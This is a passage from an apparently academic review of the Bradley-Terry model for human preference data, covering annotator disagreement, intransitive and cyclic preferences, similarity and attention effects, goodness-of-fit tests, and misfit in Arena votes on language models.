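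That last assumption is crucial. In the unsure population with weights 4, 2 and 1, a person choosing among all three answers picks A with probability 4/7. In the population with fixed rankings, 60 of the 105 people rank A first, which is also 4/7, and the shares for B and C match too. Three-way choices can't distinguish these populations because people with fixed rankings don't individually follow Luce's formula. A researcher needs several answers from the same person to tell the populations apart.

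Chidambaram and colleagues tested their method on simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice, either between two phrases or among three. The method sorted people into types and trained a language model for each. With pairwise choices, the best model for each type predicted 52%, 55% and 65% of that type's preferences. With three-way choices, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. Adding a third option improved predictions for the two opposed types but closed only a small part of the gap to models trained with the true types, which reached 71% to 77%.

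Many pairwise choices from each person would also reveal the types, but the number needed grows with the number of features in the reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per annotator can be enough under some structural assumptions. They add that how long a person takes to choose can indicate how strong the preference is.

### How reward models score disputed answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of answers. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators graded both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the researchers derived preferences from the grades. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which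 everyone had at most a slight preference.

To find out why, the researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and noted possible causes, often more than one for a pair. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Unclear prompts accounted for 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously, accounted for 14% and 24%.

They then trained Bradley-Terry reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, some on one majority label per pair and others on every annotator's label. Using 500 new pairs from each dataset, they tested whether a small gap in reward between the two responses could identify the pairs that people had seriously disputed. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed, so guessing gives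 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, trained on choices only | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, trained on ties and strength of preference too | 0.615 | 0.582 |

Both kinds of Bradley-Terry model did slightly worse than guessing. Keeping every label didn't help, so merging the labels can't be the whole explanation. Keeping them all did make the models less confident in general. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, it lowered the average probability given to the favoured answer from 79% to 67%.

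The Bradley-Terry formula allows a reward model to give disputed answers similar rewards, but the networks in these experiments didn't learn to predict which new pairs people would dispute. Even if they had, a small gap between two rewards wouldn't have shown whether people were divided or thought the answers equally good.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' version of the model with a spread was trained only on choices. It detected disputes a little better than chance, but it picked the preferred answer only 53% of the time on MultiPref, against 66% for the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. Zhang and colleagues' version avoided that drop in accuracy. It learned from ties and from how strongly annotators preferred an answer, so much of the improvement may come from the richer labels.

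### Labels merged before any fitting

Other losses occur before anyone fits a model. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) also used MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts annotated each pair. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. Even on those pairs, the two groups gave different labels in 23.6% of cases, counting ties as a label, and chose opposite winners in 9.2%.

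But both groups ranked the six language models in the dataset identically. Jha ranked the models by their average results, without a Bradley-Terry fit, and most of the differences between the groups cancelled out in the averages. Switching groups still moved a model's win rate by about 2 points, and two of the models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimated that the two rankings had a 28% chance of differing. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, the chance would be 86%, and with twenty a difference would be almost certain. This extrapolation assumes that the shifts are independent and roughly normal, and Jha had only six models to check it against.

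Averaging offers no such protection when the labels are used one at a time. Jha found that three language models used as judges all agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points. Reward models may also reflect the views of whichever group supplied their labels, but Jha didn't test that.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether choosing one winner hides other answers that people would accept. Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts about local life. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had majority support, so choosing a single winner would have discarded at least one of them. Chua and colleagues argue that such answers often reflect different but legitimate points of view. For example, one person may accept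 1957, when Malaya became independent, as the year of Malaysia's independence, while another may accept 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

The 79% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure shows that people found most answers acceptable, but not that they held different points of view. The written reasons participants gave are better evidence of different points of view.

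Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and their result is about choosing a single winner. A Bradley-Terry fit would keep a score for each of the three answers and could give two popular ones similar scores. However, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, the scores wouldn't show whether both answers were acceptable or neither was.

### Error or difference of opinion

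There is good reason for the standard practice, because annotators work quickly, miss mistakes and misread instructions, and a reward model should not learn their errors. If errors are equally likely to favour any answer, averaging removes them, and Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem shows that the resulting order is correct. The experts in MultiPref had passed the same screening but agreed only half the time, which is consistent with frequent error.

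Ignoring real differences may also do less harm than the theory suggests. Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF using three simulated types of people, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels still ranked 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the types' average reward. A model trained only on pairs where all three types agreed reached 93.9%.

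By contrast, Zhang and colleagues attribute most disputes to style and unclear prompts, and list errors as a cause of at most a quarter of them. Jha's data also fit poorly with the idea that people disagree mainly when two answers are nearly equal. Across the whole dataset, crowdworkers and experts differed on 48% of pairs from closely matched language models and 51% of pairs from widely separated ones, though many labels depended on a tie-breaking rule.

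This evidence is inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts and did not ask the annotators again. The same person might prefer the shorter answer one day and the longer one the next, in which case a dispute over length would be noise. Jha's comparison uses the average quality of the language models, but a strong model and a weak one can write equally good answers to a particular prompt.

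Several kinds of data would help to separate noise from stable differences:

- **Repeated questions.** People with fixed opinions give the same answer twice, while unsure people often don't.
- **All three pairs from one person.** In the unsure population with weights 4, 2 and 1, 18% of people would choose in a circle. In the population with fixed rankings, nobody would.
- **Choices linked by annotator.** If the people who pick the shorter answer to one prompt also tend to pick it on others, they probably have a stable taste. Shirali and colleagues show how to estimate the spread of opinion from pairs of choices by the same person.
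- **Questions with known answers.** People can hold a false belief consistently, so repetition alone can't distinguish a value from a mistake.

Datasets often lack this information. Of the four that Jha examined, one had no item judged by more than one person, and another came without annotators' identities, although Zhang and colleagues have since released its separate judgments. Measuring disagreement on a single question also takes many people. To identify the right response to one question with 95% confidence, when its true values lie 0.1 from the cut-offs, Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee requires about 15,000 people to answer twice and another 61,000 to answer once. The guarantee is conservative, and their simulations needed far fewer people. But a typical reward-model dataset has one judgment per pair, so any estimate of disagreement has to pool judgments across many prompts.

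## How intransitive preferences arise

The Bradley-Terry model could perfectly fit the disagreement among the 105 people with fixed rankings, but most mixtures of opinion break the product rule. Some also produce majority cycles, even when every person is consistent. A single person who weighs several attributes can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Similarity between items and limited attention change the sizes of the majorities so that no scores match them, but they rarely reverse a majority.

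### Consistent voters and circular majorities

Condorcet's example needs only three voters, each with a fixed ranking.

| Voter's ranking | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

If three voters rank three items A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If a third of a large population holds each ranking, all three preference probabilities are two thirds, so collecting more votes does not remove the cycle. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the three items equal scores.

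If everyone chooses by a fixed ranking, there is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. Each person's ranking can include at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A, so the shares of people holding each preference can't sum to more than 2. If all three shares are larger than two thirds, some people must be choosing without a fixed ranking.

Aggregation more often breaks the product rule without producing a cycle. The votes of 60, 60 and 88 could come from 100 consistent people: 48 rank the answers A > B > C, 12 rank them A > C > B, and 40 rank them B > C > A. There is no majority cycle, but A is the first choice of 60 people and the last choice of 40, and no scores can represent that.

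A population can depart from the Bradley-Terry model even when its members don't disagree about the order. Suppose half the population follows the model with weights 9, 3 and 1 for A, B and C. The other half can't tell the answers apart and flips a coin, which also fits the model, with equal weights. Across the whole population, A then beats B in 62.5% of comparisons, and B beats C equally often. The product rule requires A to beat C in 73.5%, but the actual share is 70%.

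### Cycles among many answers

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three answers at random and found a majority cycle in about 6% of the draws. They also proved that with many answers, at least one cycle becomes almost certain.

In their theorem, a fixed number of labelers (people who judge answers), at least three, each rank n answers. Each labeler's ranking is an independent draw from the process that produced the rankings of the 105 people, with a weight for each answer. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, then

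$$P(\text{at least one majority cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where the two constants are positive and don't depend on n. The proof divides the answers into separate groups of three. With three labelers and equal weights, each group forms a cycle with probability 1/18, independently of the others. Thirty answers make ten groups, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44%. With 300 answers it is at least 99.7%. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences accurately.

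That conclusion is stronger than the theorem, because a single cycle among hundreds of answers satisfies the theorem and may not affect the top of the ranking. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, while a fourth answer beats all of them. They do prove that such an overall winner also becomes rare as answers are added. With three labelers, its probability falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers. But neither result measures the cyclic component, which is tiny in a cycle of 51% majorities, and they leave open how large the resulting error is.

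The theorem also depends on keeping the number of labelers fixed. The rankings come from a process whose preference probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as they did for the 105 people. The population therefore has no cyclic component, and the cycles in the theorem arise from sampling a small panel. If three people are drawn at random from the population with weights 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, their majority preferences form a cycle about 2.5% of the time. With a thousand people, the majorities would almost certainly follow the order A, B, C.

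If the weights differ by at most a factor of two, the proof guarantees that a group of three answers forms a cycle with a probability of at least 1 in 13,824 for three labelers, but only about 1 in 8 million for five. The true probabilities are higher, but for answers with different weights they also fall towards zero as the panel grows. If the weights are equal, any three answers form a cycle about 8.8% of the time even in a very large panel, but every majority approaches 50%, so the cyclic component still shrinks towards zero.

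The theorem therefore applies to a small panel that ranks a long list of answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labelers usually rank only a few answers, and leave open what happens when both the panel and the list grow. For a cycle to persist in a large population, opinions have to divide into something like Condorcet's three camps.

### One person weighing several attributes

A single annotator's preferences can form a cycle when criteria act like the voters in Condorcet's paradox. For example, an annotator might choose whichever answer is better on at least two of three criteria. If the answers rank A, B, C from best to worst on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity, and C, A, B on tone, the annotator will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A every time. The shares for these three choices are each 100%, so they sum to 3. No mixture of fixed rankings could produce them, because each ranking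 agrees with at most two of the three choices.

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but doesn't trust small differences in test scores. If two applicants are within 3 IQ points of each other, the employer prefers the more experienced one, and otherwise the one with the higher IQ. Suppose three applicants have IQs of 120, 123 and 126 and six, four and two years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of their experience, but prefers the third to the first because their IQs differ by 6 points. These preferences form a cycle, even though each one is sensible.

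Several theorists in the 1950s, including the mathematician Kenneth May in 1954, had suggested that people's choices might violate weak stochastic transitivity. But Tversky lists seven preference experiments from 1953 to 1962, including one by May, and reports that none found a significant violation. Tversky therefore designed choices that would tempt people to use the employer's rule.

In the first experiment, students chose between pairs drawn from five gambles. Across the five, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. The students saw each chance as a black sector on a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. Tversky therefore expected them to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series, and the better chance of winning when they were far apart. Of 18 Harvard undergraduates,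 8 showed this tendency in a preliminary session and took part in the main experiment, where each judged every pair 20 times over five weeks.

Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly at the 5% level. With the gambles labelled a to e from largest to smallest prize, one student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their choices had been transitive.

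In the second experiment, Tversky asked students which of two college applicants they would admit, given percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. He selected 15 of 36 students and adjusted the applicants' ranks to the differences in ability that each student seemed to ignore. The students' choices were intransitive in 30.7% of the groups of three applicants. The best-fitting transitive probabilities predicted 19.9%, and the employer's rule predicted 30.2%.

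Tversky chose both the participants and the items to produce cycles, so these figures don't indicate how common cycles are. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the intransitive pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the chances of winning were further apart.

Tversky also proved a more general result about people who compare two options one attribute at a time, convert each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add these up. With three or more attributes, their choices are guaranteed to be transitive only if every advantage is proportional to the underlying difference. People violate this condition if they ignore small differences or give large ones less than proportional weight. An annotator who compares two answers point by point may well do either.

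### Intransitive people or changing minds

A person's choices can also form a cycle because the person's ranking changes. Someone who holds each of Condorcet's three rankings a third of the time is transitive at every moment, but over many choices prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability two thirds. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* by Kalenscher and colleagues, distinguish two ways of modelling variable but transitive choice. One is weak stochastic transitivity, and the other assumes that each choice follows a ranking drawn at random. Under the second, every three options must satisfy

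$$p_{AB}+p_{BC}-p_{AC}\le 1$$

This is the earlier limit of 2 in another form, since the probability of A over C is one minus the probability of C over A. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* that, for up to five options, choice probabilities that meet this condition for every three options fit some mixture of rankings. They also note that neither the mixture model nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other. Condorcet's probabilities fit a mixture but violate weak stochastic transitivity. If a person chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time but A over C only 60%, weak stochastic transitivity holds, but no mixture fits because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 is 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1.

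*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) used the mixture model to challenge the evidence that people have intransitive preferences. According to Regenwetter's summary, it found conceptual, mathematical and statistical errors in the earlier work and concluded, from old and new data, that people's choices are consistent with preferences that vary but remain transitive.

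Both sides can find support in the data from the student with the 85% reversal. The sum is above 1 for six of the ten groups of three gambles, which suggests real intransitivity. But the highest sum is 1.15, and with 20 choices per pair, that excess is only about one standard error. Chance could explain any single excess, so settling the question requires testing all the inequalities together.

Other research suggests that stable cycles are uncommon. Birnbaum (2010) tested the family of rules that includes the employer's and found that few people's choices between gambles fitted any of them. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, a review of preference tests, describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce. Psychologists haven't settled the matter, though, and Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, were still comparing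 explanations for the violations. Song and colleagues also found substantial, systematic violations in many of the 20 language models they tested on gambles from Tversky's experiment and a later one.

A person with intransitive preferences and a person who keeps changing their mind can both produce a true majority cycle. The fit discards the cycle either way, so the difference doesn't matter to a developer fitting scores to the votes. It does matter when collecting data, because asking the same questions on another day could reveal that a person's ranking has changed, whereas a person with a stable cycle would give the same answers again.

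### Similar items

People can find it easier to choose between two similar items than the items' scores suggest. The economist Gérard Debreu used this idea in 1960 to criticise Luce's choice axiom. In his example, a listener is equally likely to choose a recording of one piece of music or a recording of a very different piece. If a shop adds a second, almost identical recording of the first piece, Luce's axiom predicts that each of the three will get a third of the choices. But a listener in the mood for the other piece has no reason to switch, so its recording should still get about half.

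A related problem arises in pairwise comparisons. Suppose the second recording is the same performance with slightly clearer sound, and 90% of listeners choose it over the first. When listeners compare either recording with the other piece, taste matters far more than sound quality, so the first recording wins 50% of the time and the clearer one 51%. Since the first recording and the other piece are evenly matched, the product rule requires the clearer recording to beat both equally often, but it beats the first recording 90% of the time and the other piece only 51%.

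Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, express this with Thurstone's model. An item's value to a person at a given moment is its score plus a random term, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If two items share most of their features, their random terms tend to rise and fall together. Whatever the terms have in common cancels in the comparison, so the variance of the difference is only 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the terms. The preference probability is therefore

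$$p_{ij}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_i-s_j}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho_{ij})}}\right)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies the formula to an item whose score is 0.1σ higher than its opponent's.

| Correlation between the two items | Share choosing the better one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52.8% |
| 0.5 | 54.0% |
| 0.9 | 58.8% |
| 0.99 | 76.0% |

If every pair has the same correlation, the formula only rescales the scores, and Thurstone's model still fits. If the correlations differ, a single set of scores can match all the pairs only by coincidence. But a majority always prefers the item with the higher score, so unequal correlations break the product rule without producing a majority cycle.

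Correlation between options can change the fitted order even without creating a cycle. Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons, and someone adds C, a slightly worse copy of B. A might beat C in 61% of comparisons while B beats C in 88%. Thurstone's formula produces these shares if B and C have a correlation of 0.9995 and A is unrelated to both. A has the highest score in Thurstone's model, but B's Borda score is 64% and A's is 60.5%, so a Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of comparisons puts B first. B gains because it beats C so often, whereas the exact copy in the earlier example worked against B.

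Versions of the same language model are near-copies in this sense. Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that the problem also affects reward models, because developers often compare two answers from the same language model. They point out that votes on pairs can't reveal the full pattern of correlations, so a researcher has to decide in advance which items count as similar, using outside information such as which company made them or how alike their answers are.

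### Limited attention

An even vote may mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better but people missed the difference. Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". A subtle factual error in a fluent answer is a typical hidden difference.

Xing's model takes its form from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people examine the evidence only as far as it seems worth the effort. The log-odds of choosing answer i over answer j are

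$$\ell_{ij}=\eta_{ij}+\beta_{ij}\,(R_i-R_j)$$

R is the value a person would give an answer after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β, which can't be negative, measures how strongly the difference in R between two answers affects the choice, and it is smaller when the evidence takes more effort to examine. The term η covers influences unrelated to the answers' value, such as their order or format. When η is zero, a difference of 0.2 with β at 1 and a difference of 2 with β at 0.1 both give log-odds of 0.2. About 55% of people choose the better answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry fit treats the two pairs alike.

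If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, attention only rescales the scores. The model also fits if η is the difference between two fixed biases, one for each answer. If people habitually choose concise answers, for example, the scores will match every vote share but will include that bias, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the scores measure quality.

When attention varies from pair to pair, the log-odds around a cycle generally no longer sum to zero. Xing uses this to explain the example that nearly matches the votes of 60, 60 and 88. The true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and β is 0.4 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 2 for B and C. People notice the difference between B and C ten times as readily as the one between A and C, so the fit puts B first even though A is the best answer.

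When η is zero, the better answer never loses the majority, so uneven attention alone can't create a majority cycle, but an outside influence on one pair can. If β for A and C fell to 0.1 and the way people saw those two answers added 0.4 to the log-odds in favour of C, C would beat A with about 55% of the votes. A would still beat B and B would still beat C, completing the cycle.

The explanations from attention and similarity both involve stretching or shrinking the odds of particular pairs, but Bakshi and colleagues point out that they can predict opposite effects. Limited attention should make votes between near-copies more even than the scores imply if the copies are hard to tell apart, whereas similarity should make those votes more lopsided.

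### Why votes cannot identify the cause

Xing proved that vote shares alone can't separate value, attention and outside influences. For any values R and any multipliers β, setting

$$\eta_{ij}=\ell_{ij}-\beta_{ij}(R_i-R_j)$$

reproduces every vote share exactly. The votes of 60, 60 and 88 are therefore compatible even with C being the best answer and A the worst, if the outside influences are strong enough. Ruling out such influences helps, but only with the order. Any values that agree with every majority will then fit, with β equal to the log-odds divided by the difference in value. A could be worth 2 or 100 while B and C stay at 1 and 0. More votes would measure the log-odds more precisely without narrowing these possibilities.

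Hidden differences also take many votes to detect when the model is otherwise simple. When β is small, Xing's lower bound on the number of votes grows with the inverse square of β. To tell whether one answer is better or worse than another by one unit, with at most a 5% chance of error, any method needs at least 4 votes if β is 1 and at least 325 if β is 0.1.

How a developer should respond to intransitive preferences depends on their cause. If annotators missed a difference, the remedy is to give them more time or help. If they hold different fixed rankings, someone has to decide whose preferences should count.

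Measurements of how people choose, such as response times, can add information that the votes lack. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The choices carried 0.33 bits of information about the difference in closeness, including which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of that difference. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

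The participants also varied by a factor of six in how strongly the same difference affected their choices. If annotators vary as much and judge different pairs, that alone could make β uneven. But judging angles is much simpler than judging answers, and a quick decision about two long texts may only mean the annotator didn't read them closely.

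## Testing for misfit and what the tests have found

Even if the Bradley-Terry model is true, votes never match the fitted scores exactly, because of chance. A test of fit therefore checks whether the mismatch is larger than chance would produce. Researchers who tested votes from Arena found that it was. The mismatch is small on average but larger between closely related language models.

### How a test works

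Xing's study of Arena votes followed these steps:

1. Count the wins in each pair, drop the pairs with too few votes, and keep the largest group of items that the remaining pairs connect.
2. Fit the Bradley-Terry scores to these counts.
3. Measure the misfit, either by the deviance (defined below) or by the cyclic component's share of the squared log-odds.
4. Simulate new votes from the fitted scores many times, with the same number of votes for each pair as in the real data. Refit the scores and measure the misfit each time.
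5. Find the p-value, which is the proportion of simulated datasets that fit at least as badly as the real one.

The deviance is twice the number of votes multiplied by the average KL divergence between the observed and the predicted shares. With p̂ for the observed share and n for the number of votes on a pair:

$$D = 2\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)\big)$$

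Testing with the deviance D is a likelihood-ratio test, because D is also twice the difference in log-likelihood between the observed shares and the fitted scores. If the model is true and every pair has plenty of votes, D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of independent cycles in the comparison graph. The simulations don't need this approximation, which helps when votes are scarce.

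The votes of 60, 60 and 88 on A, B and C have one independent cycle and a deviance of 24.8. By luck alone, the deviance would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and 24.8 less than once in a million. If people had compared each pair only 25 times, with the same shares, the deviance would be 6.2, and luck alone would give a value at least that large about 1% of the time. A majority cycle of 51% in each pair is much harder to detect. The misfit is only 0.0002 nats per vote, so a test at the 5% level needs about 9,600 votes across the three pairs to have an even chance of finding it. The p-value therefore depends on the number of votes as well as the size of the misfit.

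### Counting circles

An older test, still used in several fields, is Kendall and Smith's count of three-item majority cycles. It uses only the direction of each majority, so it detects no misfit among A, B and C. It can also count cycles that arise by chance. If three items are equally good and each pair gets an odd number of votes, the majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time, even though the model holds exactly.

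Singh and Davidov measured how much evidence Kendall and Smith's count discards. They simulated tournaments of 30 items, with ten comparisons per pair and two overlapping cycles built into the results. Each outcome was a number, such as a margin of victory, instead of a win or loss. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the count detected the misfit in only 7.8% of the simulations. A version of the count that used the size of the margins detected it in 50%, and Singh and Davidov's test detected it in 82%. Their test adds up the squared residuals over all the pairs, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons.

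Including every pair can weaken this test when some pairs are compared far more often than others, because rarely compared pairs add noise but little evidence. In one simulation where the cycle lay among the most often compared pairs, the test detected it 11% of the time using all pairs and 68% of the time using only pairs with at least ten comparisons.

Singh and Davidov also applied the test to nine seasons of the National Basketball Association. In every season, it rejected the assumption that score differences explain the results, with p-values below 0.0002 in eight of them. But the misfit was of little use for prediction. A team involved in cycles in one season had a 51% chance of being involved in the next, compared with 39% for other teams. Some of that turnover may be due to chance, since two teams meet only a few times each season.

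For wins and losses, they suggest replacing the margins with vote shares and the score differences with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. This worked in preliminary experiments, but they don't consider it fully satisfactory because it doesn't account for the votes being binary. One difficulty is that luck affects a share near 50% more than a share near 90%, so a residual of the same size is less surprising near 50%. The deviance accounts for this difference.

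### How small a misfit a test can detect

Makur and Singh designed a test for wins and losses and worked out its limits. It starts from the random-walk weights, written here as π. If p is the probability that item i beats item j, the Bradley-Terry model requires

$$(\pi_i+\pi_j)\,p_{ij}=\pi_i$$

The test adds up the squared differences between the two sides over all the compared pairs. For A, B and C, the weights are 0.429, 0.421 and 0.150. A beats B 60% of the time, and their weights sum to 0.85, so the left-hand side is 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.510, which is 0.081 more than A's weight. The excess is also 0.081 for B over C and for C over A, so the misfit is circular by this measure too.

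Squaring the observed shares directly would make chance variation look like misfit, because squared errors can't cancel. Makur and Singh instead estimate the square of p, the probability that item i wins, by taking pairs of votes on the same two items and finding the proportion in which i won both. The test therefore excludes any two items compared only once.

They measure misfit by ε, which is roughly the typical difference between the true preference probabilities and those of the nearest Bradley-Terry model. With n items and k comparisons per pair, the smallest misfit that the test can reliably detect is of the order of

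$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}}$$

This rate follows from a rough argument. The squared error in each estimated share is about 1/k. There are about n² pairs, counting both orders, and their random errors partly cancel, which leaves an uncertainty of about n/k in the total. A misfit of ε adds about n²ε² to the total, so it becomes detectable once n²ε² exceeds n/k. Makur and Singh proved that no test can achieve a better rate when people have compared every pair, although their theorem does not determine the constant factor.

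With 100 items and 25 comparisons per pair, 1/√(nk) is 0.02, or two percentage points. Luck shifts the share for any one pair by about ten points. A test can therefore detect a misfit even when there is too little data to tell which pairs are responsible. But a test that sums over all the pairs can miss a misfit that affects only a few items. Singh and Davidov proved that such a test will not detect cyclic groups of three if their number grows more slowly than the number of items. A researcher who suspects particular items can do better by testing those items separately.

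### Data that cannot reveal a misfit

All these tests need cycles in the comparison graph, because without cycles the scores always fit perfectly. Singh and Davidov proved that their test has no power in this case. Makur and Singh add that no test can check pairs that nobody compared. If the scores predict that A beats C 80% of the time and nobody has compared A with C, the votes can't show whether the true figure is 80% or 40%.

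Much reward-model data has this problem because it includes only one pair of answers for each prompt. Suppose people's preferences formed a cycle among three possible answers to every prompt. If annotators saw only two of the three, the data would not show the cycle.

Adding a third answer to each prompt doesn't solve the problem if each pair gets only one vote. A circle in the votes may then be luck. For three answers with weights a, b and c, the model gives the chance of a circle in either direction as

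$$\frac{2abc}{(a+b)(b+c)(c+a)}\le\frac14$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if each pair among three answers is judged once, the chance of a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A or the reverse, is 25% when the answers are equally good and 18% when their weights are 4, 2 and 1. A dataset in which a fifth of the prompts produced circles would therefore be compatible with the model if the answers were close in quality. The direction of the circles doesn't help to test the model, since the labels A, B and C refer to different answers on each prompt.

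Repeated votes on the same answers would help, but they are expensive. A test of a single prompt needs about 46 votes to have an even chance of detecting a misfit as large as the one in the votes of 60, 60 and 88. Adding up the evidence over many prompts reduces the number needed for each prompt, but one vote per pair is still not enough.

The way people give their judgments can also rule out cycles. In PRISM, a dataset that Bakshi and colleagues used, 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. Each person's ratings put the answers in order, apart from ties, so they can't show whether that person would have formed a cycle when choosing between pairs. Neither Xing nor Bakshi and colleagues measured how often human majorities form a cycle among answers to one prompt. Their main findings are about language models compared using votes from many prompts.

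### A cyclic component in Arena votes

Xing started with 57,477 Arena votes on 64 language models, then dropped ties (31% of the votes) and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models, with 43 independent cycles.

The cyclic component made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds. In 2,000 simulations of votes that followed the fitted scores, the component due to chance alone averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of the simulations, so the observed 4.2% had a p-value of 0.008. The likelihood-ratio test gave a similar p-value of 0.007, with a deviance of 70.6 compared with about 43 expected by chance.

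The deviance also gives an estimate of the misfit with the noise removed. It exceeds 43 by 27.6, and dividing that excess by twice the number of votes gives 0.0009 nats, or 0.0013 bits, per comparison. The uncorrected figure was 0.0034 bits, so more than half of the apparent loss was noise. Xing's approximate formula gives about 0.09 bits per comparison for all the log-odds together. The fitted scores therefore capture roughly 98% of the information in these votes about which model will win, compared with only two thirds for A, B and C.

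A loss of 0.0013 bits corresponds to predictions that are typically wrong by about two percentage points. Pairs averaged about 200 votes, so chance alone would shift a pair's vote share by about 3.5 points. The votes are enough to detect the misfit over all the pairs, but not to measure it on most individual pairs.

The result held when Xing required at least 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or at least 200 (p = 0.008). It was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side: the p-value was 0.06 for the same pairs, and the result was not significant once sparser pairs were included. Xing also divided the votes by subject. The cyclic share was 8.1% for coding prompts, compared with 4.5% expected by chance, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.088). For creative prompts it was 4.1%, compared with 2.9% expected by chance, and mathematics showed no excess. Xing considers this order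 suggestive because evaluating code takes a lot of attention, but mathematics is not easy to check either.

The simulations also treat the votes as independent, which they may not be. One visitor may vote many times, and the models and voters change over the months. In a much larger set of Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues found that the squared residuals were 1.71 times as large as independent votes would give. The excess could come from misfit, from extra noise caused by repeat voting and changes over time, or from both. Xing's deviance is 1.64 times its expected value. If extra noise inflated it that much, no evidence of misfit would remain. A more specific prediction about which pairs should misfit gives stronger evidence.

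### Votes between related models

Bakshi and colleagues tested the idea that people separate similar items more sharply than the scores imply. They classified pairs of language models by how closely they were related, using public names and documentation, before looking at any votes. They then added a multiplier k to the model for each kind of relation:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=k_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)$$

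For unrelated models, k is 1. A k above 1 means the votes split less evenly than the scores imply. With k at 1.37, for example, a predicted share of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

The main dataset has 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. After dropping ties and model pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes, the researchers were left with 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs. They repeated the analysis on 135,634 votes from 2025 covering 53 newer models.

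| Relation | Multiplier, 2023–24 | 95% interval | With ties as half wins | Multiplier, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of the same model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Different sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
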